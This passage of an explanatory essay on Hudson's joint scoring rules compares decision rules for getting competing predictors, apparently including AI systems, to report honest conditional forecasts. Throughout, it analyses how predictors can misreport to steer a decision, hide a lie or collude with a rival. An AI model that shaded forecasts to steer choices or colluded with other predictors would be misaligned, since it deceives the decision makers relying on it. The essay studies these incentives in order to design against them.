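| 0.25 | 0.080 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.001 | 0 |

The limits are tight for actions that are nearly as good as a* and loose for the rest. This is convenient because a decision maker is more likely to care how close the runner-up came than exactly how bad the worst option was. The two rules hardly differ for close competitors, but they do differ for poor actions. Under the logarithmic rule, predictors can't report a probability of zero for anything that might happen, because the penalty would be infinite and a rival could profit by getting the decision maker to test the report.

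That infinite penalty leaves the joint score undefined if both predictors gave zero probability to the outcome that occurred, because the score would be minus infinity minus minus infinity. A designer who uses the logarithmic rule therefore has to forbid reports of exactly zero or set a small minimum probability.

Adding predictors loosens the limit on how far a liar can underrate an action. Suppose one of three predictors underrates action 2 and the other two are honest. If an honest predictor exaggerates to expose the lie, its own error is weighed against only half of the liar's. Under the logarithmic rule, the liar can then report a value as low as about 0.042 instead of 0.08.

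The decision maker's preferences also affect how large these errors can be. Suppose it maximises expected value, with success worth 1 and failure worth 0, and there is a third possible outcome, a windfall worth 1,000, that never actually occurs. A predictor can now make action 2 look better than action 1 by moving a probability of about 0.00025 onto the windfall and reporting everything else accurately. This barely lowers its expected score under the logarithmic rule, so it can gain by exposing even a small error by a rival. The lowest report that can survive for action 2's chance of success rises from 0.08 to about 0.24, close to the true 0.25. Hudson concludes that the best rule for limiting these errors depends on the decision maker's preferences and on what it thinks the true distributions might be.

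None of this gives predictors a strict incentive to be accurate about action 2, because a report of 0.1 earns the same as the honest 0.25. Even the more extreme errors are ruled out only if a rival is willing to misreport for profit too.

### Is this the only score that works?

Hudson also has a uniqueness theorem, meant to show that no fundamentally different score could achieve the same result. It has three versions, each with different conditions.

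Hudson claims in a preprint that if a symmetric scoring rule and a decision rule are together quasi-strictly proper, the scoring rule must be zero-sum, meaning it has the formula for Jᵢ given above, apart from an added constant. The joint score with a 0.01 penalty for one pair of reports is a counterexample, since it meets these conditions but is not zero-sum.

The formula sets the score for every combination of reports, including those in which both predictors are wrong about the chosen action in different ways. The preprint's standard restricts only equilibria, where all the rows for the chosen action are true, so no theorem about equilibria alone could determine the whole formula.

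An informal version of the theorem, published online, therefore adds the condition that honesty about the action taken must be strictly better than lying, whatever that action is and whatever the other predictors have reported. This rules out the fine. The condition is reasonable because the mechanism is meant to remove the incentive to influence the choice, and a score that also punished honesty about the chosen action would have a second, unrelated defect.

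Hudson's conference paper includes this condition in its definition of jointly quasi-strictly proper scores and changes the theorem in two more ways. The theorem's conclusion now allows the added term h(p₋ᵢ). The new condition compares a predictor's possible reports while the others' reports stay fixed, so it can't rule out a payment that depends only on the others' reports.

The conference version also requires the score to work, with some decision rule, for any complete and transitive preferences. Without this requirement, there would be easy exceptions. For example, a decision maker who wanted only the most predictable outcome, as measured by the quadratic rule, could follow one predictor's table and give every predictor a separate quadratic score. The predictor it followed would then want the same action as the decision maker.

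Even this version seems too strong when there are two predictors. We can multiply each predictor's joint score by a positive number that depends only on the rival's row for the action taken, such as 1 plus the sum of the squares of the rival's reported probabilities. A predictor can't change its own multiplier once the action is fixed, so honesty about that action is still strictly best. Copying the rival still guarantees a score of zero. One predictor's expected score is positive only if the other's is negative, so both must still expect zero in equilibrium. The rest of the proof then holds as before, for any preferences.

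But this score doesn't have the required formula. If both predictors report 0.2 for action 1 in the running example and one corrects it to 0.5, that predictor now gains 0.375 while the other loses 0.335. No term h(p₋ᵢ) can account for the difference, because under the formula, what a predictor gains after a given outcome by changing its row for the chosen action is the same whatever its rival reported, and here it depends on that report.

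*Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues) proves an older uniqueness result for ordinary betting, in which people stake money on their forecasts and nobody outside provides a subsidy. It lists several properties that such a scheme should have and shows that only one family of schemes, with a single adjustable parameter, has them all. The basic scheme in this family compares each person's score with the average of everyone's scores, weighted by their stakes. These bets don't affect what is done, so the result doesn't carry over directly to predictions that do, but a scheme for those predictions without a subsidy must also pay each forecaster out of the others' losses.

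Hudson concludes from the theorem that incentives for honest conditional predictions are unlikely to arise by accident in AI systems and that developers have to build them in. The multiplied score doesn't weaken that conclusion much, because it is just as artificial as the original and still rewards each predictor for being more accurate than its rival. But it gives a designer who wants another property, such as larger rewards for correcting a very confident rival, more scores to choose from than the theorem allows.

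## Choosing how the decision maker reads the predictions

A company that uses the joint score still needs a decision rule to choose one action from several tables that may disagree. Under optimistic-max, the company judges each action by the most favourable report on it, and this leads to a* in every equilibrium. Other rules also lead to a*, but they differ in what the company learns about rejected actions and in what happens when predictors make mistakes.

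### Why optimism matters

Suppose two predictors advise the energy company, and both know that solar has a two-thirds chance of profit and wind has a two-fifths chance. One reports both figures honestly. The other is honest about wind but reports a zero chance for solar. If the company averages the reports, solar falls to one third while wind stays at two fifths, so the company builds wind. Both predictors were right about wind, so both score zero, and the second predictor is not penalized for lying about solar.

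Under optimistic-max, the honest report is enough to get solar built, and the pessimist expects to lose 0.444 under the joint quadratic score.

A very cautious company might judge each action by the least favourable report instead. The pessimist's zero would then fix solar's rating at zero, and the honest predictor could not raise it. The honest predictor could lower wind's rating to zero too, but that would only produce a tie. If the company breaks ties in favour of wind, the original pair of tables is an equilibrium in which the company chooses the worse project.

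The same thing can happen in a market where the richest trader has the most influence on prices. Suppose a program can take either $5 or $10 and consults a market about what each choice would bring. A trader with most of the money pushes the forecast for the $10 choice down to zero and keeps the forecast for the $5 choice accurate. The program takes $5 and the market cancels all bets on the $10 choice, so the trader loses nothing and can do it again.

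*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) builds a similar optimism into a theory of how an agent with limited computing power should learn from repeated decisions. The agent considers many hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended option and a promised reward. If a hypothesis's promised reward keeps exceeding what the agent expects to get, the agent has to keep trying the recommended option. It may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the total reward from those trials falls further and further below the total promised. The agent doesn't need to test hypotheses whose promised rewards are lower than it expects to get.

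In one of their examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between a known payment and a payment equal to some distant binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1 and too hard for the agent to compute. If a hypothesis recommends the digit and promises slightly less than one half, the average payment is at least what was promised. The agent therefore learns to take the digit whenever the known payment is below one half. It finds out which promises are false by acting on them and taking any losses. A company making a single decision can't test promises this way, so it relies on a rival predictor to profit from exposing a false one.

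### The price of believing the best report

With two predictors, optimistic-max ignores one of the two reports on every action. Hudson concedes that a decision maker may be unwilling to discard half the information. Suppose one predictor gives a planned dam a 1% chance of collapsing and the other gives it 40%. A board that had promised to go by the 1% would probably break that promise. If the predictors expect this, the rule no longer deters false warnings about good dams, just as random draws fail to deter them when nobody expects the decision maker to honour the draw.

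In equilibrium the board never faces this choice, because the predictors agree about the action it takes. Real predictors make errors, though, and optimistic-max favours the actions they understand least. Consulting more predictors makes this worse. Suppose every predictor correctly reports a 0.6 chance for one project. A second project has a true chance of 0.5, but each predictor independently reports either 0.3 or 0.7 for it, with equal probability. With two predictors, optimistic-max takes the second project unless both say 0.3, so it makes the worse choice 75% of the time. Averaging the reports would do so only 25% of the time. With ten predictors, the error rate is 99.9% for optimistic-max and 5.5% for averaging.

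Small errors do limited damage. When every reported chance of success is within 0.01 of the truth, neither optimistic-max nor averaging can select an action more than 0.02 worse than a*. Hudson's preprint says that a little noise still leads to a nearly optimal action, and the conference paper adds that this holds for reasonable preferences. That qualification is necessary because the regulator who puts avoiding disaster before everything else could give up a large benefit over a rounding error.

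### Averaging the reports

The mean-max rule averages the predictors' distributions for each action and chooses the action with the best average. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* describes this kind of averaging, called linear pooling, as one of the two most studied ways to combine forecasts. The other is logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of the predictors' probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to sum to one. It would suit this mechanism poorly, because if one predictor gives an outcome zero probability, the pooled probability is also zero unless another predictor is certain of that outcome.

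Hudson proves that mean-max and the joint score are together quasi-strictly proper if there are two predictors and the decision maker's preferences satisfy an axiom called Independence. It concerns any three distributions A, B and C and any weight w above 0 and up to 1:

A ≻ B exactly when wA + (1 − w)C ≻ wB + (1 − w)C.

The axiom requires that if someone prefers A to B, mixing the same amount of C into both doesn't change that preference. Anyone who maximises an average value satisfies it, and so does the regulator who looks at disasters first.

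Averaging the predictors' reports can mislead an investor who ranks projects by average return minus variance. Suppose a project will certainly return 1, which this investor values at 1. One predictor says so, and the other claims that it will certainly return 5. The average of the two reports is an even chance of 1 or 5, with a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, so the investor values it at −1. A predictor could therefore get a good project rejected by overstating its return. Optimistic-max doesn't have this problem, because it never mixes reports.

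Many people break the axiom too, in a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. They prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The two choices differ only in the remaining 89% of cases, where the person gets $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second, whichever option they pick.

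Suppose the company uses mean-max with two predictors, and action 1 has a true chance of 0.9 while action 2 has 0.6. Both predictors report 0.01 for action 1 and 0.6 for action 2, so the company takes action 2 and both expect a score of zero. If one predictor corrects only its report for action 1, to 0.9, the average for action 1 rises to 0.455 and the company still takes action 2. But if that predictor also reports 0 for action 2, the average for action 2 falls to 0.30. The company then takes action 1, and the predictor expects to gain 0.792 under the joint quadratic score.

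In the general argument, too, a predictor can always get its rival's favourite action taken by reporting that action honestly and calling everything else hopeless. In equilibrium, each predictor must therefore be right about its own favourite, since otherwise the rival would profit from having the company take that action. If that favourite weren't a*, the rival could report a* honestly and call everything else hopeless. The company would then take a*, because the honest figure for a* is higher than the true figure for the favourite, and the rival would profit because the other predictor had underrated a*.

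Under mean-max, a predictor can understate one action's chance of success without penalty, which helps keep reports about other actions honest. In the energy case with the quadratic rule, optimistic-max lets predictors report anything from about 0.13 to 0.67 for wind in equilibrium, whereas mean-max requires them to report exactly 0.4. If one predictor reports 0.3 for wind, the other can report the true 0.4 for wind and zero for solar. The averages are then 0.35 for wind and 0.33 for solar, so the company builds wind and the more accurate predictor gains 0.01. With two predictors and a yes-or-no event, mean-max with the quadratic rule forces honesty about every action whose chance of success is more than half that of a*.

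The disadvantage is the free veto from the opening example, where a predictor with an honest rival can stop the company from building solar without losing anything. That pair of tables isn't an equilibrium, because the honest predictor would gain 0.444 by reporting zero for wind, which would get solar built. But to defeat the veto this way, the honest predictor has to foresee it and lie about wind, whereas under optimistic-max its honest table would be enough.

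Hudson also tried averaging in the simulation and found no major change from the optimistic rule. But the decision maker in those runs gave every action some chance of being chosen, so the simulation didn't test the equilibria in which the two rules differ.

### Why a third predictor breaks it

Now suppose there are three predictors. The true chances are again 0.9 and 0.6, and all three report 0.01 and 0.6. The most that any one of them can do for action 1 is to report 1 for it and 0 for action 2. The averages are then

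(0.01 + 0.01 + 1) / 3 = 0.34 for action 1

(0.6 + 0.6 + 0) / 3 = 0.40 for action 2.

The company takes action 2 whatever any single predictor reports. All three predictors are right about action 2, so none of them can gain by changing only their own report. This is an equilibrium in which the company's chance of success is 0.6 when it could have been 0.9.

With more predictors, smaller lies can cause the problem. If eleven predictors all report 0.49 for action 1 and 0.6 for action 2, no single predictor can get action 1 taken by changing its own report. The guarantees for the other rules also require no more than two predictors, so a designer who wants to average the reports can avoid the problem by hiring only two.

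A designer who does want more predictors could rely on them to act together. In a strong equilibrium, no group of predictors can jointly change their reports so that at least one member gains and none loses. In the example with three predictors, two of them could each switch to reporting 0.9 and 0. The averages would become 0.60 and 0.20, the company would take action 1, and each of the two would gain 0.396 while the third would lose, so the bad equilibrium is not strong. Hudson proves that under Independence, every strong equilibrium of mean-max leads to a*, for any number of predictors.

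This repair requires predictors who can find each other and agree on a plan. People who make AI systems compete usually hope the systems can't do this. Chun and Shachter showed that predictors who can coordinate, and whose beliefs differ, can also agree on false reports that raise their total score.

Hudson proposes a second repair, the random-mean-max rule. The company usually averages all the reports, but with a small probability ε it leaves a predictor out, and each predictor has an ε/n chance of being left out. Hudson states that this rule is quasi-strictly proper for any number of predictors. Judging by those probabilities, the company leaves out exactly one predictor at a time. If so, the claim fails in the same example.

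If ε is 3%, a predictor who corrects the report on action 1 has a 2% chance that the company leaves out one of the other two predictors. Even then, honest reports of 0.9 for action 1 and 0.6 for action 2 produce averages of 0.455 and 0.60, so the company still takes action 2. To get action 1 taken, the predictor would have to report 1 for it and less than 0.41 for action 2. That gains 0.782 in 2% of cases but loses 0.036 in the other 98%, when the company takes action 2 and tests the false report, so the predictor loses about 0.02 on average. With four predictors, leaving one out doesn't help, because the remaining three are in the position just described.

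The idea works if the company sometimes follows only one predictor. Suppose that 3% of the time it picks one of the three at random and uses only that predictor's table. A predictor with a fully honest table then gets action 1 taken 1% of the time and loses nothing otherwise, so its expected gain is 0.008. This small gain is enough to rule out the bad equilibrium.

### Following one predictor at random

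The company can also base each decision on a single predictor's table. Under the random-max rule, it picks a predictor at random and takes the action that looks best in that predictor's table.

The company needs the draw because a predictor it always followed could say solar had no chance and report wind honestly. If the rival were honest, that predictor couldn't gain by changing its table, and the rival's table wouldn't affect the decision, so the company would build wind. Under an even draw, the company follows the honest rival half the time and builds solar, and the lying predictor expects to lose 0.222.

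Hudson proves that random-max and the joint score are quasi-strictly proper for two or more predictors. This holds because a fully honest table never has a negative expected score. The company has some chance of following this table and taking a*, and some chance of following another predictor's table and taking that predictor's favourite. If any other predictor is wrong about one of these actions, the honest table has a positive expected score, which is impossible in equilibrium. So in equilibrium every predictor is right about a* and about its own favourite, which must be a*, and the company takes a* whichever table it draws.

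Random-max needs neither Independence nor a limit on the number of predictors. But out of equilibrium, it ignores even more information than optimism does. A predictor that has made a serious mistake controls the decision whenever the company draws it, even if all the others disagree. In the example where reports on the second project are 0.3 or 0.7, random-max leads to the worse choice half the time, and hiring more predictors doesn't help.

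### Testing every disagreement

All of these rules can leave false reports about some rejected actions. The disagreement-seeking-max rule removes those false reports. If the predictors' reports differ on any action, the company takes an action on which they differ. If the reports are identical, it takes the action that looks best.

Suppose the true chances for actions 1 and 2 are 0.5 and 0.25, and both predictors report 0.5 and 0.1. Under optimistic-max with the quadratic rule, these reports are an equilibrium. Under the disagreement-seeking rule, one predictor can correct 0.1 to 0.25. That creates a disagreement, so the company takes action 2 and the predictor expects to gain 0.0225.

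The same reasoning covers every row of every table. If anyone else's table has a false row, a predictor who reports every row honestly disagrees with it, so the company must take some action on which the reports differ. At least one other predictor is wrong about that action, and the honest predictor expects to profit. In the only equilibrium, therefore, every predictor is completely honest, so the reports agree and the company takes a*. This meets the strict standard that no deterministic rule can meet with a single predictor.

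It depends entirely on the predictors agreeing exactly. Suppose two honest predictors assess twenty projects and round to the nearest percentage point. Small errors make their rounded predictions differ on two of the projects, and the company has to build one of those two, however bad they are. If such errors are equally likely on any project, the chance that a* is among the two is one in ten. Hudson describes the resulting choice as random and unrelated to what the decision maker wants.

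A designer can soften this by having the company take whichever disputed action looks best, which the theorem allows. If the predictions for every action contain some noise, every action is in dispute and the rule behaves much like an ordinary max rule. The rule is dangerous when the predictors agree about the good actions and differ slightly about a terrible one, because the company must then take the terrible one.

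### Random choice among acceptable actions

A company that wants honest reports on more than one action can instead add a small amount of randomness to its choice of action. With a single predictor, it would have to give every action some chance of being chosen, including catastrophic ones. Hudson shows that with competing predictors, the company can limit the random choice to actions it would be willing to take if it knew the truth.

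Suppose three projects have true chances of success of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.02. The company judges each by its most favourable report and considers only projects within 0.1 of the best. It takes the best one 98% of the time and draws from the others in that range 2% of the time. In equilibrium, both predictors report exactly 0.5 and 0.45 for the first two projects, and the company never takes the third. Its chance of success falls only from 0.5 to 0.499. Under optimistic-max with the quadratic rule, the report on the second project could have been as low as 0.40.

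The result holds for any optimistic rule that meets three conditions:

- If a predictor makes its report on an action more favourable, the company doesn't stop giving that action a chance. A company that rejected any project with a reported chance above 0.95 as too good to be true would break this condition.
- If a predictor makes its report on an action less favourable, the company doesn't stop giving some other action a chance. A company that considered wind only while solar looked promising would break this one.
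- If a predictor changes its report on an action that has no chance of being taken, and the action still has none afterwards, the probabilities of the other actions stay the same.

The first two conditions deal with errors that offset each other. Suppose one predictor is wrong about solar and its rival is wrong about wind, so that both expect a total of zero. The first predictor would gain by copying its rival's report on solar and keeping its advantage on wind, but only if copying doesn't make the company drop wind. When the conditions hold, such a pair of reports can't be an equilibrium, and every predictor must be honest about every action with a positive probability.

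The third condition prevents false reports that nobody will test from changing the probability the company gives each action. Suppose a company considers every project whose reported chance is above the average for the list. If the true chances are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.33 and only the first project qualifies. If the predictors falsely report 0 for the third project, which won't be tested, the average falls to 0.27 and the second project qualifies too. When all three conditions hold, the company gives each action the same probability it would have chosen if it had known the truth.

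Chen and colleagues' method for a single predictor divides scores by the probability of the action taken, to cancel any preference the predictor has among actions. This method doesn't need the division, because an honest predictor with an honest rival expects a score of zero from every action and so has no such preference. The company therefore avoids enormous payments when it draws an unlikely action, and it doesn't need to know the exact probability of choosing each action.

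Predictors therefore have little incentive to be honest about actions that are rarely taken. Reporting 0.40 instead of 0.45 for the second project lowers a predictor's score by 0.0025 if the company takes that project, but by only 0.00005 on average. The company can strengthen the incentive by taking the second project more often. The third project's row remains unreliable, though the company does learn that the project isn't good enough to consider.

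The table compares the rules when each is combined with the joint score and all predictors know the true distributions.

| Decision rule | How it chooses | Guarantee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic-max (ISA-max) | Judges each action by its most favourable report | Takes a* in every equilibrium, for two or more predictors and any consistent preferences | Ignores warnings and favours actions that predictors understand poorly |
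| Mean-max | Averages the reports on each action | Takes a* in every equilibrium with two predictors, under Independence; with more, in every strong equilibrium | A predictor can block a* at no cost; bad equilibria exist with three or more |
| Random-max | Follows one table drawn at random | Takes a* in every equilibrium, for two or more predictors | One mistaken predictor can decide the outcome |
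| Random-mean-max | Averages, but occasionally leaves predictors out | Takes a* for any number of predictors under Independence, if the company sometimes follows each one alone | Leaving out only one at a time isn't enough with three or more; the reward for correcting a shared lie is small |
| Disagreement-seeking-max | Takes an action on which reports differ, if there is one | Honesty about every action in the only equilibrium, which leads to a* | Tiny errors can lead to a terrible choice |
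| Random choice among acceptable actions | Draws from the actions that look good enough, judged optimistically | Honesty about every action with a positive probability, and the same probabilities as under full knowledge | Sometimes misses a*; weak incentives for rarely taken actions |

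## Predictors who know different things or care about the result

The guarantees for joint scores assume that all the predictors have the same knowledge and want only a high score. Human advisers rarely meet either condition, and AI systems may not either.

### When one predictor knows more

Suppose action 1 has a 0.6 chance of success and action 2 has a 0.1 chance. Predictor A knows these probabilities. Predictor B is honest but badly informed, and reports 0.5 for action 1 and 0.55 for action 2. The company uses the joint logarithmic score and optimistic-max.

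| A's reports (action 1, action 2) | Action taken | A's expected score | Company's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.1 (honest) | 1 | 0.020 | 0.6 |
| 0.5, 0.1 | 2 | 0.453 | 0.1 |

If A is honest, the company takes action 1. B is only slightly wrong about that action, so A gains very little. If A lowers its report for action 1 to 0.5, B's report of 0.55 makes action 2 the favourite. A's report for action 2 is honest and B's is far off, so A expects to gain 0.453.

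Since A's expected joint score is B's error minus A's own, A wants the company to take the action that B understands least. B doesn't object, because by B's figures A's prediction of 0.1 for action 2 is badly wrong, and B would expect to gain 0.626 if the company took that action.

Other decision rules don't solve this. If the company averages the reports, A can report zero for action 1, which makes the averages 0.25 for action 1 and 0.325 for action 2, so the company again takes action 2. Under random-max, the company takes action 2 half the time even if A is honest, because that action looks best in B's table.

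A's trick works because B ranks the wrong action first. If B had reported 0.58 for action 1, A could not have put action 2 first just by understating action 1. A would have had to report more than 0.58 for action 2, which is a worse forecast than B's, so A would have lost by reporting it.

However, a predictor can gain by misreporting even if its rival has only one blind spot. Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, who worked together on an early version of the mechanism, imagine two predictors that forecast how a user will rate a film. Both are good at this, except that one always predicts a rating of zero for *Pulp Fiction*. Suppose the user has a 0.8 chance of enjoying the best film on the list and a 0.6 chance of enjoying *Pulp Fiction*. The predictor without the blind spot can report 0.81 for *Pulp Fiction*, which gets the user to watch it. Under the joint quadratic score, its own error is 0.044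 and its rival's is 0.36, so it gains 0.316, whereas it would have gained nothing by reporting honestly.

In the extreme case, the rival knows nothing and calls every outcome equally likely, so its score is the same whatever happens. Hudson points out that subtracting this constant from the other predictor's score leaves that predictor with the same reason to steer the decision as if it were alone.

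The damage is limited if the weaker predictor is never far wrong. Suppose all of B's reports are within 0.05 of the truth, A knows the truth, and the company uses the joint quadratic score with optimistic-max. A can guarantee itself a score of at least zero by reporting honestly, so it will steer the company only towards an action that it reports at least as accurately as B does. Both reports on that action are then within 0.05 of the truth. B's report also keeps the rating of a* from falling more than 0.05 below the truth. The company therefore chooses an action at most 0.1 worse than a*.

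Hudson tested differing predictions in the simulation by switching off random parts of one model, so that it gave two slightly different answers, and found that dishonesty did not return. This is encouraging evidence about small random errors but weaker evidence about a lasting blind spot, because random changes to the same model give neither answer a consistent advantage.

### When each predictor knows part of the truth

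Private information causes trouble even if neither predictor is better than the other. Suppose everyone knows that solar has a 0.6 chance of profit and, before any tests, gives wind a 0.5 chance. Each predictor then privately runs a test on wind that gives the right answer two times in three. A predictor puts wind's chance at two thirds after a favourable result and one third after an unfavourable one. Someone who saw both results would put it at 0.8 if both were favourable, 0.5 if they conflicted and 0.2 if both were unfavourable.

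Suppose A's test is unfavourable and B always reports its own estimate honestly. A believes that wind has a one-third chance. But the company will build wind only if B reports two thirds, which means B's test was favourable. So whenever the company scores A's report on wind, the tests conflict and the true chance is one half. Under the joint quadratic score, when the company builds wind, A scores 0 on average if it reports one third and 0.028 on average if it reports one half.

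A predictor should therefore report what it expects given that the company chooses the action, and that choice reveals something about what the other predictors reported. Dynomight's coin prices went wrong for a similar reason. Hudson spent much of the project trying to find a joint score and decision rule that would make predictors with private information report their own beliefs, and now doubts that such a pair exists.

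Even if both predictors reported honestly, the company could choose the worse project. If the tests conflict, optimistic-max follows the report of two thirds and builds wind, although solar is better. Averaging the reports gets this case right but fails in others. If solar's chance were 0.7 and both tests on wind were favourable, both predictors would report two thirds and the company would build solar, although wind's chance given both tests is 0.8.

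### Letting predictors answer again

The company could publish the reports and ask the same questions again. If the first answers for wind were one third and two thirds, each predictor could work out the other's test result. Both would then say 0.5, and the company would correctly build solar.

Hudson conjectures that this can work in general. If predictors start from the same beliefs and then receive private signals, some combination of joint score and decision rule should make their repeated public predictions converge on the beliefs that make the best use of everyone's information. Hudson compares this to Aumann's agreement theorem, which says that people with the same starting beliefs cannot disagree once their estimates are common knowledge.

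The conjecture is unproved. Aumann's theorem assumes the estimates are sincere, but a predictor may gain by misleading its rival in an early round. Suppose both tests are favourable and A reports one third in the first round. B takes this to mean that A's test was unfavourable, and settles on 0.5. In the final round A reports the correct 0.8, the company builds wind, and A gains 0.09 under the quadratic score. The company could also score the first round, where this lie would lower A's score by 0.2. But nobody has shown that some way of scoring the rounds removes every profitable lie of this kind.

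The conference version of Hudson's paper still lists unequal information as a problem for future work. It suggests studying predictors that learn one another's information over many rounds and measuring how much they regret their earlier reports. Other researchers have found results relevant to parts of the problem.

*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) discusses market experiments in which traders tried to work out the order in which three genes activate each other. When each trader's information was private and others could learn about it only from prices, the results were volatile. When all the information was public, the final price matched the correct probability in every case. The paper therefore recommends that experts publish their information directly. This suggests that predictors should exchange evidence as well as predictions, although the traders in these experiments had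 no decision to influence.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2023) describes another approach, which scores forecasts without using the outcome. Predictors report publicly in turn, and after each report the market has a fixed chance of ending. Most predictors earn more the better their forecast matches the final report, and the last few receive a flat fee. Since no payment depends on the outcome, a decision maker could in principle score forecasts for rejected actions in the same way. But the final report is only another opinion, so if everyone expects later predictors to repeat a false figure, each predictor earns more by repeating it too.

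Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, use a signal that the decision maker already holds. Say a company has privately tested a product line, and the test comes out well with probability two thirds if the line will succeed and one third if it will fail. The company asks the predictors to forecast its test result. A predictor who gives the line a 0.8 chance of success should answer

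0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6.

The company can infer an estimate of 0.8 from the forecast of 0.6, then use its own test result to raise the estimate to 0.89 if the result was good or lower it to 0.67 if it was bad. It scores the forecast against the test result whatever it decides to produce, so predictors gain nothing by influencing the decision, and the company never has to choose at random.

If the company has no signal of its own, it can give one predictor a share of the profits in return for that predictor's signal. It can also pay two predictors when their signals agree, with a penalty for agreeing blindly. Either way, the people who supply the signal must not collude with those who forecast it. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulation with two actions, learning agents performed nearly as well as a model with access to everyone's information.

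The company must know or learn how its signal relates to success, and a noisy signal weakens the incentive to report honestly. In the example, misstating the chance of success by 0.3 moves the forecast by only 0.1, so the quadratic penalty is 0.01 instead of the 0.09 it would be with a direct test of the outcome.

### One predictor recommends, another forecasts

In Oesterheld's alternative to joint scoring, one predictor recommends an action and another forecasts what will happen if the company takes it. The company follows the recommendation, pays the recommender in proportion to how good the outcome is, and scores the forecaster with an ordinary proper scoring rule.

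This works even if the two have different beliefs. The recommender's pay does not depend on the forecast, so it picks the action it thinks best. The forecaster cannot change the choice, so it does best by being honest. If A is the recommender in the first example, it recommends action 1. B then reports 0.5, and the company gets its 0.6 chance of success.

However, the arrangement doesn't combine what A and B know. If B is the recommender, it chooses action 2, and A forecasts a 0.1 chance of success. The company can see that something is wrong but has to go ahead with action 2. If a bad forecast could cancel the recommendation, the forecaster would again influence which action the company tests, and would have reason to block actions that are hard to predict.

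Oesterheld suggests some partial remedies. One is to show the forecaster the recommender's estimate before the forecaster answers, which improves the forecast but not the choice. Another is to show the recommender a full table from the forecaster before it recommends an action. This could improve the choice, but it also gives the forecaster a reason to mislead the recommender.

He also mentions auctioning the right to decide, where the winner chooses the action and receives the value of the outcome. With success worth 1, A would bid up to 0.6 and B up to 0.55, so the better-informed predictor would win. But if B had wrongly given action 2 a 0.65 chance of success, B would have won. Like optimistic-max, an auction favours the most optimistic predictor, although in an auction that predictor bears the loss from overestimating.

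Joint scoring can serve preferences that Oesterheld's arrangement can't. Suppose a council wants a fair procedure for deciding which of two districts gets a new clinic. Its three options give the northern district a chance of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and it prefers the one closest to even. If the recommender's payment depends on which district gets the clinic, the expected payment at 0.5 is exactly midway between those at 0.1 and 0.9, so the fair procedure can never pay the recommender the most. Under joint scoring, the council reads the reported chances and picks the procedure closest to even. The same goes for any other consistent ranking of distributions that doesn't come from an average value.

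The council could fix the split by paying the recommender more or less depending on how close the forecaster's reported chance was to even. But the recommender would then choose the procedure that the forecaster believes is fair, and the arrangement would no longer work when their beliefs differ.

### Predictors who prefer one of the actions

A predictor may also care about the decision itself. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who must choose between the park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. The mayor asks the local weather forecaster, who is related to the hall's owner, how likely rain is.

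Suppose the mayor books the hall if the forecast is at least 0.4, the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.3, and a booking is worth 0.05 to the forecaster. Under the quadratic rule, an honest report has an expected score of −0.21. A report of 0.4 lowers the expected score to −0.22 but adds the 0.05 from the booking, for a total of −0.17, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating.

Boutilier's remedy is a compensation rule that pays the expert a proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the decision. If the mayor books the hall, she deducts 0.05 from the forecaster's score. The forecaster's total then equals the proper score, so honesty is optimal again. Boutilier proves that when the mayor knows the expert's interests, every proper payment has this form. The expert doesn't need to know the mayor's threshold, as long as the mayor promises to deduct the right amount for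 the decision she makes.

The mayor's case is easier than the energy case because she will see whether it rained no matter where she holds the ceremony. But the same deduction works with a joint score. If the company subtracts from each predictor's joint score what that predictor privately gains from the action taken, the predictor's score and private gain add up to the original joint score, and the proof for optimistic-max applies as before.

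Deductions may drive experts away. If the forecaster thinks the mayor would book the hall without any advice, staying silent may be worth more than answering honestly. To prevent this regardless of what an expert expects the decision maker to do, answering honestly must be worth at least as much to the expert as its favourite decision. This can require a payment as large as the difference between the expert's gains from its most and least favoured decisions. Boutilier therefore advises choosing experts who have little stake in the decision, whose interests agree with the decision maker's, or who can be required to answer. When several experts report in sequence, the necessary subsidy generally grows in proportion to their number.

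The decision maker may also know the expert's interests only roughly. If she knows each one to within δ and always uses, say, the middle of the range, the expert can gain at most δ by lying. Under the quadratic rule, an expert who can gain at most 0.01 has no reason to move a report by more than 0.1. Such a lie can change the decision only near a point where the decision switches, and there the decision maker is almost indifferent between the options. Boutilier suggests making the penalties for errors steepest around these points.

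Competition alone offers weak protection against outside interests. In the energy case, suppose B is honest and A secretly profits if the company builds wind. To get wind chosen, A has to report just over two thirds for a project with a two-fifths chance, which lowers its expected joint quadratic score by 0.071. If each point of score is worth $1,000, an interest of less than $71 would not make the lie worthwhile. But if wind were only one percentage point worse than solar, the lie would cost A ten cents. To stop a $1,000 interest from leading the company to a project even one percentage point worse, each point of score would have to be worth $10 million. If the company knows about the interest, deducting it from A's payment is far cheaper.

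No score, however large, deters a predictor who doesn't care about money. In *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Huang and Shoham study a trader who only wants to raise the forecast as much as possible. In equilibrium, this trader pretends to have received one of the most favourable signals, and varies which one. They propose limiting how far a single trade can move the price. Optimistic-max has no such limit, so a predictor like this could get any action taken by reporting that it is certain to succeed. Capping how far a report may differ from the others would help, but it would also hinder an honest predictor trying to correct a lie that the others share.

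Sometimes the people who have the information also have preferences that should count. Monroe and Waggoner (2024), in *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions*, consider a group choosing a project that also affects outsiders, for instance through carbon emissions. The members first forecast the effects on outsiders, then buy votes at a total price that rises with the square of the number bought. Simulated voters represent the outsiders. Every project has some chance of being chosen, and dividing the forecasting rewards by that chance removes the incentive to vote for a project just to increase one's reward.

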